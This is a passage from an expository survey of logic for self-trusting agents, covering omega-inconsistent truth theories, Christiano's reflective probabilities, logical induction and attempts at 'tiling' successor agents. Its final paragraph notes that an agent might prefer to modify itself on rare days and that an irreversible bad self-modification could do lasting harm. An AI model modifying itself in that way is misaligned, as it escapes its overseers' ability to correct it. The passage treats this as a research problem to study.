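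Pablo Cobreros and colleagues suggested in 2013 that McGee's theorem doesn't apply to STT because the theorem's proof chains inferences, but Fjellstad derived the ω-inconsistency of STT without chaining. This ω-inconsistency doesn't rule out the standard numbers. M and all the sentences "Mₙ is true" have the value ½, which is enough for a theorem, so "some Mₙ is not true" can be a theorem alongside every instance of "Mₙ is true".

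So ω-inconsistency excludes standard numbers only if theorems have to be fully true. But because a theorem of STT needs only the value ½, an agent using STT can't always detach a conclusion from two theorems. The agent has all the classical induction axioms but can't rely on earlier theorems as lemmas, which is much the same difficulty as in LP.

### Can one live with ω-inconsistency?

Some logicians think FS is acceptable as it stands. Fjellstad cites Halbach and Horsten, and Michael Sheard, who point out that FS proves no false arithmetical sentences and proves that the theorems of arithmetic are true. Gupta goes further in *In praise of a logic of definitions that tolerates ω-inconsistency* (2018) and argues that any logic of circular definitions has to tolerate ω-inconsistency.

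Gupta's revision theory treats truth as a concept with a circular definition. One starts with any guess about what the defined word applies to, uses the definition to revise the guess, and repeats. What matters is how a sentence behaves in the long run. Suppose we define a word G as follows:

x is G exactly when every number below x is G, but not every number is.

If we start by guessing that nothing is G, the first revision makes 0 the only G. The next adds 1, the next adds 2, and so on. Each number eventually becomes G and stays G through all later finite revisions, but after each of these revisions some numbers are still not G. If we accept every sentence that holds from some finite revision onward, we accept "0 is G", "1 is G" and so on, along with "some number is not G". The numbers are standard throughout, so the conflict comes from how we read the process.

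Gupta argues that ω-consistent versions of the theory lack workable proof systems and prevent truth from expressing the generalizations we need it for. A more recent version casts doubt on this. It has proof systems, and it fixes in advance how many extra revisions to allow, so only finitely many of the sentences "n is G" count as true and the ω-inconsistency disappears. For any finite list of sentences, a large enough limit gives the same verdicts as Gupta's theory.

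The main objection to tolerance is that adding truth shouldn't change what the numbers are, which Barrio and Da Re also argued against truth in Łukasiewicz logic. Hannes Leitgeb, whom Fjellstad quotes, writes that such a theory "should not mess up its intended ontological commitments". STT and Gupta's definition show that an ω-inconsistent theory can keep the standard numbers. FS can't, because in a classical model one of the sentences Mₙ has to be untrue, and its n can't be standard.

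If an FS agent proves that some later agent will press the button, then one will press it, because FS proves no false sentences about programs. But the procrastination paradox returns if the agent's goal mentions truth, for example if the goal is that some later agent will write down an untrue Mₙ. The agent can prove that a successor that lists M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on will eventually write down an untrue one, and it can also prove of each step that the successor won't do so at that step.

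## Probabilities in place of truth values

The Friedman–Sheard theory keeps classical logic and weakens the principle about truth. Another way to weaken that principle is to give a system a symbol for its own probabilities instead of a truth predicate. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked this out in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), while trying to get around the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for successor agents. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a classical language can't contain its own truth predicate.

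### Outer reflection

The system gives every sentence A a probability p(A) from 0 to 1, and P⟨A⟩ is the system's own term for that number. The probabilities must be *coherent*, meaning that one can distribute a total weight of 1 over models of a base theory, such as Peano arithmetic, so that p(A) is the weight of the models in which A is true. Theorems of the base theory then have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0. We call the system *certain* of A if p(A) = 1.

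Coherence alone doesn't connect P with p. The connection comes from *outer reflection*, which holds for every sentence A, including those that contain P, and for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < p(A) < b, then p(a < P⟨A⟩ < b) = 1.

So if a < p(A) < b, the system assigns probability 1 to "P⟨A⟩ is between a and b". The converse holds with non-strict inequalities. If the system assigns this statement any positive probability, then a ≤ p(A) ≤ b, because otherwise it would assign probability 1 to P⟨A⟩ lying in some interval outside this one.

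*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, illustrates the principle with a sentence W equivalent to "P⟨W⟩ is less than 0.3". If p(W) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that, and p(W) would have to be 0. If p(W) were below 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that, and p(W) would have to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p(W) is exactly 0.3. The system assigns probability 1 to P⟨W⟩ being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to P⟨W⟩ being below 0.3. It can locate its own probabilities within any margin of error, however small, but cannot determine them exactly.

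### Why such probabilities exist

Brouwer's theorem, which supplied truth values in Łukasiewicz logic, concerns functions that map each point to a single point. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem extends it to functions that map each point to a set of points, and gives conditions under which some point belongs to the set it is mapped to. The existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

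1. Treat each coherent assignment p as a point in a cube that has one dimension for every sentence. The coherent assignments form a closed, convex region of this cube.
2. For each p, list every sentence "a < P⟨A⟩ < b" for which a < p(A) < b really holds. Let F(p) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of everything on the list.
3. F(p) is never empty. Take the standard numbers and let P⟨A⟩ stand for p(A). Every sentence on the list is true in this model, so putting all the weight on it gives a member of F(p).
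4. F(p) is convex, because a mixture of two assignments that are certain of the list is also certain of it.
5. F has no sudden jumps. Suppose that p₁, p₂, … approach p, that q₁, q₂, … approach q, and that each qₙ belongs to F(pₙ). If p(A) is strictly between a and b, then so is pₙ(A) from some n onward. From there on qₙ is certain that a < P⟨A⟩ < b, and therefore q is too. So q belongs to F(p).
6. By Kakutani's theorem, some p belongs to F(p), and this p satisfies outer reflection.

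Step 5 needs the strict inequalities. If the principle covered a ≤ p(A) ≤ b, the numbers pₙ(A) could approach b from above without entering the interval. No other proof could prove that version either, because W is a counterexample. Applied to the interval from 0.3 to 0.3, the principle would make the system certain that P⟨W⟩ is exactly 0.3, and W would be false.

Infinitely many dimensions cause less trouble here than in fuzzy set theory, because coherence doesn't require the value of "for all n, A(n)" to be the infimum of the values of its instances. The system can assign probability 1 to each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and still assign probability 0 to "for all n, A(n)".

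The proof gives no method for finding p, and no program can compute it. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post noted that a computable function can't even give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a value above ½ and every refutable sentence a value below ½. An agent that reasons with p is therefore an idealization, and later work replaced p with computable beliefs that improve over time.

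### A sentence that requires non-standard numbers

Let G be equivalent to "P⟨G⟩ is less than 1". If p(G) were below 1, then by outer reflection p would assign probability 1 to "P⟨G⟩ < 1", and therefore to G. This is a contradiction, so p(G) = 1.

The system therefore assigns probability 1 to P⟨G⟩ < 1. But p(G) > 1 − 1/n for every n, so by outer reflection the system also assigns probability 1 to P⟨G⟩ > ½, P⟨G⟩ > ⅔, P⟨G⟩ > ¾, and so on. Arithmetic implies that if P⟨G⟩ < 1, then P⟨G⟩ ≤ 1 − 1/n for some n. So the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that such an n exists and also, for each particular number, to the claim that n is not that number.

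So all the probability is on models with non-standard numbers, in which P⟨G⟩ is infinitesimally less than 1. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) describes this as a bad failure of the *Gaifman condition*, which requires the probability of "for some n, A(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "A(0) or … or A(n)" as n grows. Here the probability is 1 but the limit is 0.

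No complete theory about P can have positive probability either. For any sentence B with positive probability, there is a sentence like W that splits B into two parts, each at most two-thirds as probable as B. A complete theory contains one part from each such split, so repeated splitting forces its probability to be 0.

### Induction survives in full

The original theorem applies only to base theories whose axioms don't contain P, which excludes induction for formulas containing P. But these induction axioms are easy to add. The proof uses the base theory mainly at step 3, which needs a model in which P stands for p. That model has the standard numbers, where induction holds for every property. So one can require every induction axiom to have probability 1 and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. A commenter on the announcement made the same observation about axioms of set theory that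 contain P, and Christiano agreed that it should work.

Full induction therefore holds as an axiom schema, in classical logic, with a conditional that obeys modus ponens. The numbers can still be non-standard. Let A(n) be "P⟨G⟩ > 1 − 1/n". The system assigns probability 1 to A(1) and to each particular step from A(n) to A(n+1). If every step held, A would hold of all numbers by induction. The system assigns that probability 0, so it assigns probability 1 to the claim that some step fails. By induction, each model then has a last number with property A, and this number is non-standard.

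Induction here rules out gaps in a model's numbers, but it can't remove nonstandard numbers because the language has no formula for "standard number" to apply induction to.

### Inner reflection is impossible

Outer reflection is a fact about the system, stated from outside. An agent would like the system itself to believe the corresponding law, *inner reflection*:

for all A, a and b, if a < P⟨A⟩ < b, then P⟨a < P⟨A⟩ < b⟩ = 1.

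Let I be the sentence "P is coherent, and inner reflection holds". Every coherent assignment that satisfies outer reflection gives I probability 0. Considering sentence G is enough to prove this. If I had even a small positive probability, conditioning on it, perhaps repeatedly, might strengthen the system.

1. p(G) = 1, by **outer reflection**, as above.
2. Suppose that G and I both hold. Then P⟨G⟩ < 1, by the choice of G.
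3. P⟨P⟨G⟩ < 1⟩ = 1, from line 2 by **inner reflection**.
4. P⟨G⟩ = 1, from line 3, because G is equivalent to "P⟨G⟩ < 1" and P is coherent.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so G implies that I is false.
6. p(I) = 0, from lines 1 and 5.

The system can be certain of its own coherence, because the model in step 3 of the existence proof makes "P is coherent" true. But the proof can't require inner reflection for every p, because inner reflection is true in that model only if p already satisfies outer reflection.

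One can try to weaken the inner principle by allowing a small error ε in both places:

if a < P⟨A⟩ < b, then P⟨a − ε < P⟨A⟩ < b + ε⟩ > 1 − ε.

For any particular A, a, b and ε, the system already assigns probability 1 to this. Suppose it assigned positive probability to an exception. Then it would also assign positive probability to a < P⟨A⟩ < b, so p(A) would be between a and b, possibly at an endpoint. By outer reflection, the statement that P⟨A⟩ is in the wider interval would have probability 1. By outer reflection again, the system would assign probability 1 to P giving that statement a probability above 1 − ε. The exception would then have probability 0, which contradicts the assumption.

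But an agent wants the general law for all sentences at once, and being certain of every instance doesn't make the system certain of the law. Christiano reportedly has a proof that the general law is impossible when ε is small, using a variant of the Liar built from a function with no approximate fixed point, but no careful version seems to have appeared. Another suggestion was to let ε depend on the sentence A, but nobody found a rule for choosing it.

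### What a parent agent gains

The system does escape Löb's theorem in one respect. For every sentence A, it is certain of

if P⟨A⟩ = 1, then A.

If p(A) is 1, the system is certain of A anyway. If p(A) is less than 1, the system is certain that P⟨A⟩ is less than 1, so the "if" part is certainly false. An agent that relies on proofs can't have this schema for its own theory. Löb's proof doesn't apply to P because the first fact it uses about provability doesn't hold for P, since the system is certain of G but also certain that P⟨G⟩ is not 1.

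Certainty about each instance might be enough for a single successor choosing among finitely many actions, but it isn't enough for an endless sequence of successors, because of the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent presses a button unless it is at least 99% probable that a later agent will. Let Eₘ be "agent m or some later agent presses the button". Then agent m presses exactly when P⟨Eₘ₊₁⟩ < 0.99.

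1. Suppose that p(Eₘ) < 0.99.
2. Then p(Eₘ₊₁) < 0.99, because Eₘ₊₁ implies Eₘ.
3. The system is certain that P⟨Eₘ₊₁⟩ < 0.99, by **outer reflection**, and so it is certain that agent m presses.
4. Then p(Eₘ) = 1, which contradicts line 1.

So p(Eₘ) is at least 0.99 for every m. Agents that act on these probabilities each leave the button to someone else, so nobody presses it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar argument for agents that consult a *reflective oracle*. This device, derived from Christiano's logic, answers questions about the probable behaviour of programs that have access to the same oracle.

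This failure is worse than its counterpart in Łukasiewicz logic, where an agent could trust the theory's claims about programs because they were purely arithmetical. Here the agents' decisions depend on P, so "some agent presses the button" is a statement about P, which is the kind of statement that can be wrong.

Even an agent with no successors can choose badly. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described a choice between $5 for certain and a bet that pays $10 unless H is true, where H is equivalent to "P⟨H⟩ is less than 0.1" (the dollars are illustrative). By the argument used for W, H has probability 0.1, so the bet is worth $9. Yet some assignment satisfying outer reflection seems to make the agent certain to take the $5, because the agent calculates that H would be more than 50% likely if it took the bet. Since p(the agent takes the bet) is 0, that conditional probability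 is a ratio of two infinitesimals inside the system, and outer reflection does not constrain it. Another participant had run into similar cases and concluded that applying the theory to decisions would need further ideas.

Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that the team had not yet worked out whether or how the result solved the Löbian obstacle.

### Probabilistic comprehension

The announcement also mentioned "whispers" of a set theory in which every condition A defines a set S with

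P⟨x ∈ S⟩ = P⟨A(x)⟩.

MIRI promised a further paper applying the result to set theory, but none seems to have appeared. A reader later asked what had happened to unrestricted comprehension, and nobody answered.

Christiano's remarks suggest why comprehension was harder to add than induction. The induction axioms are true over the standard numbers whatever P stands for, but the new comprehension axioms are false for some choices of P. For Russell's condition, x ∉ x, comprehension requires P⟨S ∈ S⟩ to be ½, the same value as in Łukasiewicz logic, and most coherent assignments violate this.

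The principle also might not have been very useful. Naive comprehension lets one replace x ∈ S with A(x) within an argument, but two sentences can have the same probability without being equivalent. In Russell's case, S ∈ S and S ∉ S each have probability ½ but are never true together. A reasoner could infer A(x) from x ∈ S, or the reverse, only when it was certain, or nearly certain, of one of them. Induction for a set of numbers defined this way would still need a separate argument.

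### Ranges of probability over the standard numbers

Campbell-Moore keeps the standard numbers by giving some sentences a range of probabilities. She argues against excluding self-referential sentences from the language, because they can arise by accident. Suppose a candidate announces that he gives little credence to anything the next Prime Minister says today. If he wins the election, he has made a statement about his own degree of belief in that statement.

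Her construction combines Kripke's stages with a set of possible worlds. Each world has the standard numbers and its own probability measure over the worlds. Each stage assigns truth values to as many sentences as possible at every world. The sentence "A has probability at least r" becomes true at a world once the worlds where A is already true have a total measure of at least r, by that world's measure. It becomes false once the worlds where A is already false have a total measure above 1 − r.

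For example, suppose A is true in the first of three equally likely worlds, false in the second and undecided in the third. "A has probability at least 0.3" is then true, and "A has probability at least 0.7" is false because A would have probability only ⅔ even if it became true in the third world. "A has probability at least 0.5" stays undecided. If A is never decided in the third world, its probability is the range from ⅓ to ⅔.

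Sentences that don't depend on themselves get an exact probability, while the Liar gets the range from 0 to 1. If the measures on the worlds are countably additive, both ends of the range satisfy the Gaifman condition, so "for some n, A(n)" can't have positive probability when every finite disjunction of its instances has probability 0.

The final models are classical, as in KF. Campbell-Moore's axioms add laws of probability to KF and include full induction. They fully describe the models only when combined with the ω-rule, which no agent can use.

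Part of inner reflection survives in these models. Introspection as usually formulated is inconsistent, but Campbell-Moore restates it with a truth predicate:

if "A has probability at least r" is true, then it has probability 1,

and similarly for "A does not have probability at least r". Both hold as general laws about all sentences, provided that each world is certain of its own probability measure. They are harmless because for a problematic A neither sentence is true.

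However, the probabilities no longer follow classical logic. If L is the Liar, the range for "L or not L" has a lower end of 0, and the range for "L and not L" has an upper end of 1. An agent using the axioms can prove "L or not L", as KF does, but can't give it a positive lower probability. So the agent can't generally be certain of what it or its successor proves.

The ranges might help with the button. In a chain of agents, each could leave the button to others only if the *lower* end of the probability range for a later press is at least 99%. At the least fixed point, that lower end is 0, so an agent following this rule will press the button.

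### Axioms for probability without levels

One can also write down axioms for a single probability symbol and see what they prove, rather than construct probabilities and ask what is true of them. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) studies two such theories in classical logic. Both have exact probabilities, full induction, the ordinary laws of probability, and a rule for inferring P⟨A⟩ = 1 from a proof of A.

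The weaker theory, RKf, requires only that probabilities add up for finitely many alternatives. It has a model over the standard numbers, so it is ω-consistent, and it proves no new arithmetic, even with full induction. The stronger theory, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It proves at least as much arithmetic as the Friedman–Sheard theory, since one can translate "A is true" as "A has probability 1". However, it is ω-inconsistent, by McGee's argument. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as inconsistency and recommend RKf.

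Christiano's system goes wrong by violating the Gaifman condition, while RKσ goes wrong by asserting it, because the two theories place different requirements on P. In Christiano's system, P must match the probabilities the system actually assigns, and sentence G then forces the numbers to be non-standard. RKf connects P with the reasoner's actual probabilities only for theorems, so P can even be a function that gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. This lets RKf keep the standard numbers, but it also means that RKf describes little of how a reasoner's beliefs relate to themselves.

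RKf gives a clear answer about successors. An agent that can't prove its successor's theorems true might settle for

whatever the successor proves has probability 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent theory containing RKf proves this principle about itself. RKf proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so a theory containing RKf that proved the principle would also prove that 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems. It would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

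They leave open whether a conditional version is consistent. In this version, if "the theory proves A" has positive probability, then A has probability 1 conditional on it. Applied to 0 = 1, this principle would make the agent certain of its own consistency without proving it, much as Weaver's system proves that its consistency is assertible. It seems the most promising of these principles for an agent, though nobody appears to have settled whether it is consistent.

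A more ambitious form of trust is the *reflection principle* that Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs over time. If I learn that tomorrow I will give A probability a, I should give A probability a today. An agent that treated its successor like this would adopt whatever probabilities the successor turned out to have. The version for a single time states that the probability of A, given that P⟨A⟩ = a, is a. Many philosophers have taken this to be uncontroversial, but it is inconsistent with RKf. The proof again uses G:

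1. Given that P⟨G⟩ = 1, G is false, so its conditional probability is 0. The **reflection principle** requires that probability to be 1, so "P⟨G⟩ = 1" must have probability 0.
2. "P⟨G⟩ = 1" is equivalent to "not G", so "not G" also has probability 0, and P⟨G⟩ = 1.
3. Line 2 is now a theorem, so "P⟨G⟩ = 1" has probability 1, by the **rule for theorems**. This contradicts line 1.

Christiano's system violates a version of the principle for intervals. Given that P⟨W⟩ is between 0.3 and 0.31, W is certainly false, but the principle would give it a probability of about 0.3.

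The version over time avoids that inconsistency, but it creates a problem for agents that build copies of themselves. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that if van Fraassen's principle holds and the agent's probabilities are the same today and tomorrow, the agent can't be certain today that they are the same. A parent that deferred to its successor in this way therefore couldn't be certain that the successor shared its probabilities, even when it did.

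## Logical induction: trusting one's own later beliefs

No program can compute the probabilities in Christiano's system, so no agent could use them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with probabilities that a program, called a *logical inductor*, computes and revises every day. "Induction" here means learning from evidence, not mathematical induction. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains that a logical inductor gives more weight to methods of prediction that have done well so far.

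Mathematical induction still holds in this setting. The system works over an ordinary classical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and has no truth predicate. A program computes the probability it assigns to a sentence on a given day, so arithmetic can already define that probability, and the usual induction axioms cover every statement about these probabilities. But the system's estimates of its own probabilities are only approximate and become reliable only with time.

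### Prices and traders

The construction uses an imaginary stock market with a share for each sentence A, which pays $1 if A is true. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(A), is the system's probability for A on that day. A slow process also publishes theorems, for example by publishing on day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day. The orders may depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices. The trader must also produce its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

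A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of truth values that respects the connectives and makes the published theorems true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, is bounded below but not above. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploits the market.

For example, if a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents, a trader could buy one a day and gain 50 cents on each once the theorem was published. The criterion also constrains the prices of sentences that the theory never settles. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total, but they are worth at least $10 once "A or B" is published.

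Brouwer's theorem again shows that suitable prices exist. For a single trader, we adjust any list of prices by raising the price of each sentence the trader buys by the size of the order and lowering the price of each sentence it sells by the size of the sale, keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. A program can search for rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most $1 in total.

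Garrabrant and colleagues handle all efficient traders at once by giving each a limited budget and combining their scaled-down orders into one large trader. This large trader exploits the market if any of the individual traders does.

The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent probabilities. More usefully, a theorem's price can get close to 1 before the theorem is proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and no proof covers all inputs at once. For large n, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to 1 by day n, even if the program would finish running on that input only long afterwards. The same holds for any list of theorems that one can write down efficiently, however hard they are to prove.

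### A sentence about its own price

For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Lₙ that is equivalent to

Pₙ(Lₙ) < p,

or "my price on day n is below p", for some fixed p between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(Lₙ) tends to p as n grows.

Take p = 0.8. If the price of Lₙ on day n were 0.7, Lₙ would be true, and each share bought for 70 cents would eventually pay $1. If the price were 0.9, Lₙ would be false, and each share sold for 90 cents would eventually be worthless. A trader could exploit either mistake if it kept happening, so the price has to approach 0.8.

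Continuity is essential here because a trader that bought at any price below 0.8 and sold at any other price would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must make no trade at some price in between. The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can exploit the remaining difference.

Unlike the Liar, each Lₙ is true or false, because anyone can compute the price on day n and compare it with p. After that day, the price of Lₙ moves towards 1 or 0. The price reflects uncertainty about the sentence only while the answer depends on the price the system is about to set.

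Other statements about current prices behave similarly. Suppose a program can efficiently list sentences A₁, A₂ and so on. On day n, the system assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement "Pₙ(Aₙ) is between a and b" if the price is inside that interval by more than a small margin, and a probability close to 0 if it is outside by more than the margin. Both the margin and the error shrink towards 0 as n grows. This is an approximate form of outer reflection that a computable system can satisfy.

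### The self-trust theorem

A parent agent wants to know what to conclude if its later self finds A likely. Let Aₙ be a sentence from an efficiently computable list, let pₙ be a threshold that the market's prices can determine, and let δₙ be a positive width, also efficiently computable. Let f(n) be a later day, computable in time polynomial in f(n). Define a weight wₙ as follows:

- wₙ is 0 if the later price, P_f(n)(Aₙ), is at most pₙ.
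- wₙ is 1 if the later price is at least pₙ + δₙ.
- Between those two prices, wₙ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

Write Eₙ for the expected value according to the prices on day n, and count Aₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

Eₙ(Aₙ · wₙ) ≥ pₙ · Eₙ(wₙ) − eₙ,

where the errors eₙ tend to 0. Roughly, given that the system will later assign Aₙ a probability above pₙ, it already assigns Aₙ a probability of at least about pₙ.

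The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold, where wₙ jumps from 0 to 1. Let Aₙ be equivalent to "the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is below ½". That price will be very close to ½, and on day n the system assigns about equal probability to its being below ½ and to its being ½ or more. Aₙ is false whenever the price is ½ or more, so the left side of the inequality is 0, but the right side is about ½ · ½, or ¼.

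The softened threshold gives the right answer. If pₙ is ½, a later price just above ½ makes wₙ close to 0, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. If pₙ is 0.49 and δₙ is 0.005, wₙ is almost certainly 1, and the theorem requires Aₙ to have a probability of at least about 0.49, which it does, since its probability is about ½. The system therefore trusts a later price that is near ½, but it doesn't have to trust that price conditional on exactly which side of ½ it falls.

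Van Fraassen's reflection principle is stronger than this and has problems with self-reference. The weaker theorem is still quite informative, unless the agent thinks it is very unlikely to hold the later belief in question. In that case, Eₙ(wₙ) may be smaller than the error, and the inequality provides almost no information.

### Single sentences and whole theories

Suppose a successor that uses Peano arithmetic reports that it has proved Aₙ, and that the proof has at most g(n) symbols, where g is any computable function. Consider the sentence

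if Aₙ has a proof of at most g(n) symbols, then Aₙ.

Peano arithmetic proves this for each n, because either such a proof exists, in which case Peano arithmetic proves Aₙ, or a finite search shows that there is none. These sentences are easy to list, so their prices on day n tend to 1, even if the search would take far longer than n days. An agent can therefore give the successor's claim a high probability without checking the proof, whereas Weaver's machine had to check it.

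Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about consistency. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most g(n) symbols" tends to 1. The same holds for any stronger theory with a computable list of axioms, such as standard set theory, if it is consistent.

Removing the limit on length changes the result. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it proves A. The limiting probability of a sentence that the theory doesn't prove is below 1, so the system never becomes certain of this implication when A is unprovable. In particular, the limiting probability of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1. The limiting probabilities give some weight to models in which a non-standard number codes a proof of a contradiction.

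No computable method can avoid this kind of failure in general. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no such method can both have coherent limiting probabilities and satisfy Gaifman's condition, which requires that seeing every instance of a law lead to certainty about the law. So an agent can come to trust its successor's proofs one at a time, for proofs of any computable length, without ever becoming certain that all of them are sound.

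Suppose each agent leaves pressing the button to later agents whenever "someone will press it eventually" is at least 99% likely. The theorems above don't rule out endless delay, because that sentence can keep a positive probability even if it is false. But suppose each agent waits only if a program that simulates the later agents is at least 99% likely to reach a press within g(n) steps, where g is computable. If nobody ever pressed the button, that probability would tend to 0, by another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. Some agent would then press it, so endless delay is impossible.

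### Attempts at tiling

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions. The simplest way to build an agent from one is to have it take the action with the highest expected utility at the current prices. One can then ask whether this agent would rather be replaced by something that chooses differently.

A June 2018 result covers a restricted case in which utility is a known, continuous function of the agent's infinite sequence of actions, and the agent compares its own choices with a list of actions produced in advance by an efficient program. If the agent can correctly value "whatever I choose", even after someone has altered a few of its recent actions, then for any fixed number of steps it comes to expect at least as much utility from its own choices as from the list.

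The proof extends trust one step at a time, and each step holds only approximately. The number of steps can't grow with n, because new errors may appear before the old ones have shrunk. An agent might be confident that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but stay on land because it doubted that it would keep swimming at every stage. The heap paradox in Łukasiewicz logic has the same form. The result also excludes programs that react to their surroundings or to the agent's prices, and most successors worth building do at least one of these.

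In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, from August 2018, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer called Diffractor tried looking only one step ahead. The agent chooses an action together with a successor, under four assumptions:

- The expected utility of "I do whatever I choose" equals that of the action it actually chooses.
- The environment is fair, so that an action isn't worth less because a particular kind of agent chose it.
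- The agent can work out what a rival policy would do next and copy it. Without this, an agent that half remembers a dance has a reason to hand over to a program that knows the steps.
- The agent's expected utility given an action matches what it expects its later self to assign given that action.

An expected-utility maximizer that trusts its later judgement chooses another maximizer as its successor. When the time comes to act, that successor can copy whatever a rival would do, so its choice will look at least as good as the rival's. Because the agent trusts that later judgement, the rival can't look strictly better now.

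The argument requires exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies them only in the limit. The argument also fails if the agent sometimes explores by taking random actions, because the successor then doesn't always choose the best action. But without exploration, the agent has no reliable estimates for actions it never takes.

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. The post calls it "emphatically false in general" and relies on a special case, in which the later self is certain whether the agent took the action. A commenter objected that a logical inductor doesn't become certain of every truth, even in the limit. Diffractor replied that the proof needs only facts settled by the day in question, but became less confident about the assumption during the discussion. Diffractor was also unsure how such an agent would handle the procrastination paradox.

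Progress since then has been modest. In 2024, Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentioned only a "limited tiling result" for logical induction. The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues proves a further theorem for agents that decide step by step, in which the agent does reason about its own decision rule. However, the theorem requires the agent to estimate the value of its best choice as accurately as if it already knew which choice that was. This is like a chess player knowing how good the next move will be before finding it.

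Demski and colleagues want to use a logical inductor to make the theorem more realistic, but see two obstacles. First, their agent does what it would have committed to at the outset, when a logical inductor's prices can be almost anything. Second, a policy must cover every possible state of the agent's beliefs, but a sentence describing a whole state is far larger than any the market currently prices. An unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat addresses the size problem. Demski and colleagues have only a conjecture about the full combination.

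*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* takes up that paper's theorem and lets the agent learn the value of its choices instead of knowing it from the start. An error in this estimate doesn't grow in the proof. The document argues that, under further assumptions about how the agent's choices interact, the advantage the agent sees in modifying itself tends to 0 on average over time. The agent could still prefer to modify itself on infinitely many days, as long as those days become rare. A single bad modification on one of them could do lasting harm if the agent can't reverse it.
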